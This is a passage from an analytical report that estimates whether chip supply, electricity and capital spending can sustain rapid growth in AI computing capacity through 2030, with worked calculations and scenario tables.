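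This estimate is rough because most chips installed in 2026 predate Rubin, Patel's figure seems to include other chips in the rack that Epoch AI leaves out, and total wafer supply has grown since 2025. But Nvidia has even less room to expand on the 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia alone would take about 70% of 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. Taking the rest would increase Nvidia's supply by only half a doubling (log2(1 ÷ 0.7) = 0.5) and leave none for other companies.

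Dylan Patel says consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, so AI's share must be below half. If it is between 25% and 50%, it can double only once or twice before reaching 100%. Those doublings would take a lot of memory from consumer devices, because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as the memory they use. One AI chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM uses as much wafer area as the memory in 72 to 96 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each (288 × 3 ÷ 12 and 288 × 4 ÷ 12).

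Patel says phones and PCs have no more memory capacity to give up, but he also expects them to lose much more. The price of ordinary memory has roughly tripled, to about $12 a gigabyte, and he forecasts that phone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to between 500 million and 600 million in 2027. Suppose 550 million fewer phones are sold, and each would have had 6 gigabytes (an assumed average, since most would be cheap models). That would free enough capacity to make 3.3 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, or 0.8 billion to 1.1 billion gigabytes of HBM. That much HBM would be enough for 3 million to 4 million AI chips, about 11% to 15% of the 26 million that DIGITIMES expects in 2027, so halving the world's phone sales would supply only a small part of one doubling.

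### Patel's lithography limit for 2030

Patel expects the main limit to move from clean rooms and memory to EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. He starts from the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips, which he puts at 55,000 on the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 for memory.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures for the 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 × 20 | 1.1 million |
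| All exposures per gigawatt | 1.1 million + 0.9 million for the other wafers | 2 million |
| Exposures per machine per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | 591,000 |
| Machines per gigawatt per year | 2 million ÷ 591,000 | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |
| Machines in 2030 | 250 to 300 now, plus 70 to 100 a year | about 700 |
| AI chips per year | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 gigawatts |

The 200 gigawatts is an upper limit, because reaching it would require using every EUV machine in the world for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is 52 gigawatts a year, or about a quarter of that limit.

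Nearly all the inputs are Patel's own estimates. His figure of 20 exposures per 3-nanometre wafer is plausible, because Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* cites about 25 for TSMC's first version of the process and 19 for a cheaper one. If the figure were 25, the ceiling would fall by about 12%.

Patel's figure for the speed of the machines is more doubtful. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times his figure. Machines in a factory run more slowly than their rating, partly because their speed depends on the dose, the light energy each wafer needs, as SemiAnalysis explains. Patel's figure of 591,000 exposures a year is close to the 540,000 implied by a rule ASML published in 2018 (45,000 a month × 12). But machines have become much faster since then, and Patel says he ignored such improvements for simplicity. If the fleet averaged 115 wafers an hour, half the current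 rating, the ceiling would rise to 307 gigawatts.

The next table shows several scenarios, all of them extrapolations. It starts from 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026, the middle of Patel's range, and assumes that performance per watt keeps improving 1.34x a year, or 3.2x over four years. Patel's 200 gigawatts would be 8 times the 2026 level, so the computing power added each year would grow 8 × 3.2 ≈ 26x over those four years, doubling about every ten months.

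| Case | EUV machines in 2030 | Gigawatts a year | Doubling time of computing power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 | 10 months |
| Other products keep half the capacity | 700 | 100 | 13 months |
| ASML reaches 110 machines a year in 2028 and stays there | 755 | 216 | 10 months |
| ASML keeps growing 30% a year after 2028 | 864 | 247 | 9.6 months |
| Patel's fleet, but at 115 wafers an hour | 700 | 307 | 9 months |

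The computing power of new AI chips has recently doubled every nine months. Only the last row matches that pace, and it leaves no EUV capacity for phones, PCs or cars. To double every six months, additions would have to grow 256x in four years. That would take 25 × 256 ÷ 3.2 = 2,000 gigawatts of chips in 2030, ten times Patel's ceiling. Serving capacity could grow faster than computing power if each chip served more users per calculation.

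The machines also need factories. At Patel's ratios, 200 gigawatts would take 12.2 million advanced logic wafers a year, about 3.6 times the 2025 supply. Production would have to grow about 30% a year for five years, even if every wafer went to AI. The 200 gigawatts would also take 34 million memory wafers a year, or 2.8 million a month. Patel thinks the memory makers may reach a million a month. If he means a million from each of the three makers, AI would need nearly all their output.

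### Could the industry get around these limits?

**Older factories.** Companies can make 7-nanometre chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead of EUV. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this might work well enough, since Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 is about a third as fast as the later Blackwell at 16-bit calculations. Dylan Patel replied that the difference in use is much larger, because a model has to be spread over more chips when each one is smaller, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. He says Blackwell runs some large models about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, Hopper, when each user receives 100 tokens a second.

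That example partly weakens his argument, because Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of factory process. Most of the gain came from better chip design and networking, and designers could use some of those improvements on 7-nanometre chips too. Patel accepts this, and thinks old factories might make AI chips again if computing becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

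**New entrants.** The most credible new entrants are in packaging. According to UDN, Amazon plans to use Intel's rival process, EMIB, for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a future TPU in 2028. In logic, Elon Musk wants to build Terafab, a factory in Texas that would process a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but could not quickly develop a process for making advanced chips. TSMC is considering working with Terafab, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such factory. A new factory for advanced chips would also need EUV machines from ASML.

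**China.** Chinese factories make their 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines from ASML, and export controls bar them from buying its EUV machines. Patel expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps about 100 a year, though he calls that number a shot in the dark. He thinks China will also have working EUV machines by then but won't be able to produce many. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. Chinese output could therefore matter a great deal by 2035, but will probably add little to the world's advanced chipmaking capacity before 2030.

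**Higher prices.** Supply has already responded more than Patel expected. In March he thought ASML would make a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, even under very aggressive expansion. By July, ASML was studying a plan to reach about 110 in 2028. Marc Hesselink, an analyst quoted by Euronext (2026), took this as a sign that lithography constraints were easing. By July, TSMC also expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated.

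Buyers could pay for more machines. The 3.5 machines that Patel allots to each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and its chips cost about $50 billion, so even doubling ASML's prices would add only 2.4% to the total. But training optics specialists and building mirror factories takes time, however much buyers pay. ASML can also make each machine faster. The model due in early 2027 should process 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. ASML is developing a High Productivity Platform for a larger gain, but IO+'s *The limits of innovation* (2026) says it will arrive only in the early 2030s, after the deadline on Google's slide.

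## Can enough electricity be supplied?

If better hardware is the only source of power savings, there won't be enough electricity for capacity to grow a thousandfold in five years. AI data centres would need about 7,000 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2030, twice the average output of all the world's power stations. Slower growth is much more feasible. Depending on the forecast, the power available in 2030 would be enough for AI's total computing power to double every 10 to 16 months. The supply depends heavily on whether US developers can build their own gas plants, because the grid is expanding too slowly to supply them.

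### How much power does AI use now?

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 GW in late 2025, Business Today reports. Epoch AI made the estimate by multiplying the number of chips sold by each chip's maximum power draw, which gave 11.8 GW, and then by 2.5 to include cooling, networking and other equipment. It derived the 2.5 from a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 racks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* instead says that a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, which would lower the total to about 24 GW.

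The 29.6 GW is the power data centres would need if every chip sold ran at full power at once. Business Today describes it as power they were using, but some chips had not yet been installed, and installed chips often run below their maximum.

Power capacity also differs from energy, which is power multiplied by time. A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, or 55 GW on average. That total includes the many data centres that do no AI work.

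AI's power capacity probably reached about 60 GW by the end of 2026. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that data-centre power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), from SemiAnalysis, forecast that the US would add 21 GW of data centres in 2026. Co-author Dylan Patel says the US has over 70% of AI data centres, so the world would add about 30 GW (21 ÷ 0.7), which is the amount needed to double to 60 GW. This is only a rough check, because some of the new sites won't run AI.

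### What would each doubling time require?

The next table extrapolates from 29.6 GW at the end of 2025. It assumes that computing power per watt keeps improving 1.34x a year, the rate in leading AI supercomputers, or 4.32x over five years:

power needed = 29.6 GW × growth in capacity ÷ 4.32

The last column shows how fast service per watt would have to improve if power could grow only tenfold, to about 300 GW.

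| Doubling time | Capacity growth in five years | Power needed at end of 2030 | Share of world output | Yearly gain per watt needed to stay at 300 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,024x | 7,000 GW | 200% | 2.5x |
| 7 months | 380x | 2,600 GW | 74% | 2.1x |
| 9 months | 102x | 700 GW | 20% | 1.6x |
| 12 months | 32x | 220 GW | 6% | 1.3x |

The table takes the world's average electricity output as 3,500 GW, which fits the IEA's figures. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, so total demand would be about 31,700 TWh, or 3,600 GW on average. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives their share in 2024 as 1.5%. Data centres used about 415 TWh that year, given that their use grew 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, which implies average world demand of about 3,200 GW. Both shares are rounded, and output is somewhat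 higher than demand because some electricity is lost in the wires.

Doubling every six months would still require too much electricity under different assumptions. If data centres drew 70% of their capacity on average, they would still use 4,900 GW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, which would lower the power needed to 5,600 GW. Epoch AI's data on the largest sites imply a similar rate. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months and the record for electric power every ten, so computing power per watt has grown by a factor of 2^(12 × (1/7 − 1/10)) = 1.43 a year.

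But serving capacity per watt can improve faster than that. By Epoch AI's figures, agent capacity per unit of computing power rose 1.77x in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying this by the hardware rate of 1.34x gives 2.4x per watt. That is close to the required 2.5x even before software improvements, but the year included an unusually large gain from Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The IEA also finds that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. That would be far more than enough if people kept requesting the same tasks, but video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 despite the efficiency gains. Serving capacity could therefore double every six months with 300 GW, but only if most of the extra service comes from models that use little energy.

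### What do forecasters expect by 2030?

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The agency thinks shortages of chips and electrical equipment have made faster growth less likely in the next few years, though it sees room for more after 2030.

Other forecasts are higher. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. At the yearly doubling given in the same article, the US would pass 100 GW much sooner, in the spring of 2028, if it started with 70% of the world's 29.6 GW, or about 21 GW.

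Estimates of the starting point vary widely. In an August 2025 report, the research institute EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that US AI capacity was about 5 GW and would rise to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. Anthropic expected the US to need at least 50 GW by 2028. The research organisation RAND extrapolated from chip supply to a worldwide total of 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

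Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that yearly US additions will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If additions grow at a steady rate, they will total 236 GW over the five years. If 70% of new sites are in the US, the world would add 337 GW over the same period, bringing the global total to about 367 GW.

The next table converts four of these forecasts into doubling times for computing power, again with efficiency growing 4.32x over five years:

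doubling time in months = 60 ÷ log2(growth in power × 4.32)

| Forecast for 2030 | Growth in AI power from 2025 | Doubling time of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| IEA: AI-focused electricity use triples | 3x | 16 months |
| Ostrovsky: 100 GW in the US, or 143 GW worldwide | 4.8x | 14 months |
| RAND: up to 327 GW worldwide | 11x | 11 months |
| Ontiveros and colleagues: about 367 GW worldwide | 12x | 10 months |

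Under the most optimistic forecast, there would be enough electricity for AI serving capacity to double every nine months until the end of 2027, when the power needed and the power supplied would both be just over 100 GW. A year later, that pace would need 197 GW, but the forecast supply is 162 GW.

### How many announced gigawatts are real?

Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, is due to exceed 9 GW of capacity by 2029. In April 2026 it had 0.3 GW in operation, according to Epoch AI. Six more US sites were under construction.

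Many other projects are much less certain. An investor's opinion article in Fortune (2026) says more than 2,600 GW of proposed projects are waiting to connect to the US grid, over twice its installed capacity. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW in total, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET. Developers can't complete all of these projects.

Even a permit is weak evidence that a power plant will be built. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that one company in Texas paid $900 and waited less than a month for a permit to build a 560-megawatt (MW) fuel-cell plant. The company didn't have to show that it had a customer, financing, equipment or gas.

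Estimates also differ for projects due in a single year. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says nearly half of the 12 GW of US data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis disputes this and expects 21 GW, so the two disagree about how much capacity companies planned as well. The NYU DRI figure groups delays with cancellations, although a delay of a few months matters much less.

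### Why does a grid connection take years?

Before connecting a data centre or power plant, US grid operators study how it would change the flow of electricity and whether their lines need upgrading. The median wait for a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months, according to Works in Progress. Many projects fail even after signing connection agreements. In PJM, the grid that covers much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, such failures have totalled about 24 GW since 2020. Ontiveros and colleagues blame refused permits, late equipment and a lack of finance.

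**Equipment.** Gas turbines, and the transformers that raise a power plant's voltage for the grid, now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. NYU DRI puts the wait for transformers at four to five years. As a result, developing a gas plant takes at least four years instead of about two. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, too few gas plants are under construction for the US to add even 10 GW of gas capacity in either 2026 or 2027.

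Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build, and the US will probably add more than 20 GW of each per year. But solar farms all produce at about the same time of day, and most new batteries run for only two to four hours. Grid planners therefore count only a small part of each new gigawatt as firm capacity, which is the capacity they can rely on at peak demand. The US adds barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to over 20 GW by 2030, and factories and other customers need some of it.

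The spare capacity left for new data centres is

firm supply − peak demand − required reserves

Ontiveros and colleagues expect this to turn negative for the US as a whole by 2027. PJM's auction for the year starting in mid-2027 secured about 134.5 GW, about 6.5 GW less than the grid needs to meet its reserve target. A utility may promise a data centre 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone delivery to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

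### Can data centres make their own power?

Developers can avoid the wait by installing generators on their own side of the electricity meter (behind-the-meter power). Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such plants, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. But these plants will power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the US by the end of 2026.

Large gas turbines are sold out until after 2030, so developers are buying other machines. The number of manufacturers that have won orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centres has risen from 12 to 22 in the past year. Many make reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders much as a car engine burns petrol. OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each.

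Together those engines can produce at least 2,125 MW (500 × 4.25), about 1.5 times what the computers need. Some of the extra power goes to cooling, and a site without a grid connection needs spare engines for breakdowns and repairs. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve. The 75 GW on order would therefore meet 44 to 58 GW of demand (75 ÷ 1.7 and 75 ÷ 1.3).

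The IEA is more cautious, expecting 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. Its satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of US projects had started clearing land or building. SemiAnalysis counted orders several months later, so some of the difference may come from new orders, but a power plant can take years to start running after it is ordered.

Air-pollution permits are one reason. A simple gas plant faces a full federal review if it could emit more than 250 US tons of any one pollutant a year. Holbrook and colleagues use the example of a 250 MW plant that emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour:

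250,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.1 grams = 219 million grams, or 241 US tons

A 1 GW plant with the same controls would emit nearly four times the limit.

The developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico tried to avoid that review by dividing its power supply into two plants, each with emissions just under 250 tons. State officials objected that they couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developer lowered the limits slightly, but after 7,155 public comments it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity without burning the gas and should cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%. In August 2026 the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit process. The gas pipeline was also due that month but has been delayed until at least February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect it to arrive a few months after that.

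Off-grid plants also have to cope with sudden changes in demand. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the chips' demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such jumps wear out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries.

Workers are scarce too. SemiAnalysis estimates that US data-centre construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Builders can assemble more of the electrical and mechanical equipment in factories, which cuts on-site labour by about 63%.

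### Could batteries or flexible demand free up the grid?

Utilities build the grid for the hottest days, when demand is 10% to 20% above average, so part of it sits idle for most of the year. Patel estimates that with enough batteries, or extra plants that run only at peak times, the US could free up about 20% of its grid for data centres. On a grid of roughly 1,000 GW, that would be 200 GW.

Data centres could also use less power at peak times. Ostrovsky reports that cutting their annual energy use by 0.25% would make room for 76 GW. That equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year (8,760 × 0.0025), though in practice operators would make partial cuts over more hours. Many of Meta's AI data centres already aim for 99% availability, which allows for four times as much lost work.

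Texas has started to write this into its rules. A flexible data centre can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator reduce its demand, for example from 150 MW to 100 MW, when power lines are overloaded. Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible demand could release tens of gigawatts, but they doubt many data centres will adopt it soon, because of commercial and regulatory obstacles. Patel also concedes the regulation would be difficult.

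Batteries help less with long shortages. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover short peaks, adding more does little to improve reliability, because the remaining risk comes from longer shortages. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth rapid swings in demand.

### Would it be easier abroad or in orbit?

China can add power much faster than the US. It built 355 GW of new generating capacity in 2023, while the US built 29 GW, according to figures from the think tank Ember that Azhar cites. But export controls limit the chips that Chinese data centres can buy. Patel says construction is faster in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, though most AI data centres are still in the US. The Gulf has become riskier. Epoch AI expects a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in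 AI, and the IEA reports that data centres have been attacked in conflict zones.

Elon Musk wants to put data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful and building permits aren't required. Patel doesn't expect this to make sense before 2030. He says energy is only 10% to 15% of the cost of an AI cluster, so free electricity would save little. About 15% of new Blackwell chips also need attention after installation, and some have to go back to the manufacturer. Musk replies that chips rarely fail after an initial test period. But if testing the chips on Earth, packing them and launching them takes six months, the chips lose a tenth of a five-year working life.

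Large models also need fast connections between many chips. Starlink satellites exchange about 100 gigabits a second, while each chip in a modern cluster has a faster connection than that. Orbital data centres might become attractive once electricity and land are scarcer than chips, which Patel thinks could happen after about 2035. Until then, moving data centres to orbit would not relieve the main shortage, which is of chips.

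### Local and state limits

A power company or a court can stop a project even if the country has enough electricity overall. AEP Ohio has paused all new data-centre connections because its grid can't handle the demand, according to NYU DRI. Texas regulators can refuse to let a data centre take power from an existing plant, or attach conditions. Both arrangements that Texas had approved by May 2026 require the data centre to reduce its demand or switch to backup power in an emergency, and the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

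Opposition often focuses on pollution. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines there. Cleaner equipment can also draw opposition. Hilliard, Ohio, appealed against an air permit for fuel cells at an Amazon data centre, although their emissions were low enough to avoid the full federal review.

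Companies can look for a state that allows power plants more readily. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, just across the border in Mississippi, where it could run turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. The state then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

Rising electricity bills could broaden opposition to data centres. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. But an earlier study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower retail prices, because utilities could spread grid costs over more sales. Ostrovsky considers the overall effect unclear. New data centres are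 more likely to raise bills now that the grid has little spare capacity, unless developers pay for the new power plants and lines.

### Will power or chips run out first?

Patel argues that power won't hold back AI in the US because companies can get around the grid and add power faster than factories can make chips. Works in Progress calls the availability of electricity the "primary bottleneck", but blames slow connections rather than a shortage of energy. These views are partly compatible, since Patel's argument doesn't depend on the grid keeping up, and his own colleagues say it can't. Running the 200 GW of chips that Patel gives as the ceiling for production in 2030 would take 240 to 260 GW of electricity, including cooling and other losses.

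**Cost.** Patel assumes that AI companies will pay heavily for speed. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, but he thinks they could afford $3,500. If the price of electricity doubled, the cost of running an H100 would rise only from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. The estimated cost of Microsoft's planned plant with Chevron in Texas is consistent with his view. Latitude Media puts it at $7 billion for 2.5 GW, or $2,800 per kilowatt.

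Holbrook and colleagues go further and claim that a $5 billion power plant for a 1 GW data centre could pay for itself in 20 days. They assume 1 GW of serving capacity can earn $100 billion a year. In March, Patel expected Anthropic to need about 4 GW for another $60 billion of yearly revenue, which is only $15 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the plant would cost four months of revenue. It would still be worth buying if the alternative were to wait several years for a grid connection.

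**Time.** High prices don't guarantee quick delivery. Ostrovsky thinks US supply will "probably" keep up with demand, and points out that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. But the 84 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2030 is 600 times that. Even if data centres received all 20 GW of firm capacity that the grid might add that year, on-site plants would have to supply the other 64 GW. To have 30% to 70% extra capacity, developers would need 83 to 109 GW of new generators in a single year, more than they now have on order.

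Suppose the IEA is right that on-site gas will supply at most 27 GW by 2030. If US data centres also got all the firm capacity added to the US grid, about 88 GW over five years, they could add 115 GW. If the US still built 70% of the world's AI data centres, global capacity would reach about 194 GW instead of 367 GW. In this extrapolation, AI's computing power would double about every 12 months instead of every 10, and at the end of 2030 it would be about half as large as it would otherwise have been.

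## Who can pay for it?

If spending keeps growing at its recent rate, it will be enough to double the computing power added each year about every nine months. But the largest buyers can no longer fund that growth from their own businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Doubling every six months through hardware alone would cost about $100 trillion a year by 2031, close to the world's current annual output.

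### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

Alphabet's capex guidance has more than doubled, from $91–93 billion for 2025 to $195–205 billion for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. The table shows how those plans changed, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

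| Plans as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $200 billion | $175-185 billion | $115-135 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | over $640 billion |
| July 2026 | $220 billion | $195-205 billion | $130-145 billion | $175 billion | $720-745 billion |
| October 2026 | $220 billion | $195-205 billion | $135-145 billion | $170 billion | $720-740 billion |

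Microsoft lowered its figure because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, so the cut doesn't suggest that it was short of money.

The plans imply that spending will grow 1.77x, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. Chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49x a year, so the computing power bought should grow 1.77 × 1.49 = 2.6x. That is close to the 2.5x growth in added computing power that Epoch AI measured from chip sales. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so the same calculation for 2025 gives 410 ÷ 250 × 1.49 = 2.4x. The match is partly luck, since performance per dollar has improved unevenly and capex also pays for buildings.

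None of the four has published a spending figure for 2027. Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives a figure of $300 billion for Alphabet, but its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, postponed any details until the next quarter's results.

Outside estimates of total spending in 2027 can be turned into doubling times with the same formula:

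| Estimate for 2027 | Growth in computing power bought | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2.1x | 11.5 months |
| $1.163 trillion | 2.4x | 9.5 months |
| $1.3 trillion | 2.7x | 8.5 months |

Fitzgerald considers the first figure likely. The second is the top of Bank of America's estimate, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). 王 (2026) reports the third as an industry expectation in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report results, three with negative free cash flow"). The two higher estimates may cover more than four companies, in which case the true doubling times are longer. A six-month doubling would require $1.95 trillion in 2027 (725 × 4 ÷ 1.49), far above all three figures.

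These estimates could still be too low. Analysts' average forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

### The bill after five years

The next table extrapolates from $725 billion in 2026, with performance per dollar still rising 49% a year, or 7.34x over five years:

spending in 2031 = $725 billion × growth in capacity ÷ 7.34

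The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year. If output grows 3% a year after inflation, it will reach about $139 trillion in 2031.

| Doubling time | Growth in capacity | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2031 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,024x | 2.7x | $101 trillion | 73% |
| 7 months | 380x | 2.2x | $37.5 trillion | 27% |
| 9 months | 102x | 1.7x | $10 trillion | 7% |
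| 12 months | 32x | 1.3x | $3.2 trillion | 2% |

Doubling capacity every seven months would take about as large a share of world output as the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. Present spending is on course to pay for doubling every nine months, because the largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending about 70% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Doubling every nine months would take five times that percentage, and of world output rather than US output.

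The table treats all capex as if it bought chips. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and network equipment, and 35% to data centres. A data centre's cost depends more on how much power it supplies than on how fast its chips are. If 35% of the bill instead falls only as fast as performance per watt improves (1.34x a year, or 4.32x over five years), the nine-month bill rises to $12.5 trillion:

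chips: 0.65 × 725 × 102 ÷ 7.34 ≈ $6,500 billion

buildings: 0.35 × 725 × 102 ÷ 4.32 ≈ $6,000 billion

Other companies buy AI hardware too. Epoch AI says worldwide AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Starting from that figure would make every bill in the table 38% higher.

Faster gains in efficiency would lower the bill. In the year to mid-2026, the capacity to serve agents rose 1.77x per unit of computing power. Combined with a 1.49x gain in computing power per dollar, this meant each dollar bought roughly 2.6x as much capacity. If that happened every year, spending would have to grow only 1.5x a year for capacity to double every six months, and would reach about $5.8 trillion in 2031. But the industry would need another jump like the one from Nvidia's Blackwell chips every year.

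### When spending overtook operating cash

Large technology companies have mostly paid for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash they collect from customers minus running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure (capex). A profitable company can have negative free cash flow because it pays for a server upfront but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

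In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the capex and operating cash flow of five companies, the four above and Oracle. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

That proved about right. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations generated $542.9 billion. Spending had never before exceeded operating cash in that comparison, which goes back to 2011. For the third quarter alone, Binance Research estimates $230 billion of capex and $199 billion of operating cash, as reported in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). Subtracting those figures from the nine-month totals leaves a surplus of about $17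 billion for the first half. Advisor Perspectives (2026) says spending first exceeded cash in the second quarter, which is possible if most of that surplus came in the first quarter.

Epoch AI did less well on individual companies:

| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
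| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, at −$5.9 billion, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). In the third quarter its operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion, a deficit of $9.1 billion. Without a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine, the deficit would have been $3.9 billion. Stocks of TPUs that Google was preparing to sell also added to it.

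Alphabet is in no danger of running out of money soon. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that the company held $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a $9.1 billion deficit every quarter for seven years. But Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet's guidance implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, and that analysts expect negative free cash flow until the quarter ending in September 2027.

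In Epoch AI's trends, operating cash grows 1.23x a year and capex grows 1.70x. If both trends continue, operating cash will cover 72% of capex one year after the two are equal, 52% after two years and 20% after five. Outside funding would then have to cover about $8 trillion of the $10 trillion needed for nine-month doubling in 2031. If capex grew only 1.34x a year, enough for capacity to double every twelve months, operating cash would still cover about 65% of it after five years.

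S&P Global Ratings is more optimistic about the companies' finances. According to 王, the agency expects six large builders, including SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Recovery would require their operating cash flow to grow faster than their capex, so either revenue must surge or the build-out must slow.

### Who supplies the rest?

The five companies have already cut the cash they return to shareholders through buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026. That freed $68 billion, but cutting the remaining buybacks would free little more.

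The companies have also borrowed heavily, selling $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Amazon alone raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. Microsoft, which can still pay for its capex with cash from its operations, priced $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*.

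Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lose $900 billion in market value because of AI"). Those three companies sell AI chips, so they would be helping to finance demand for their own products.

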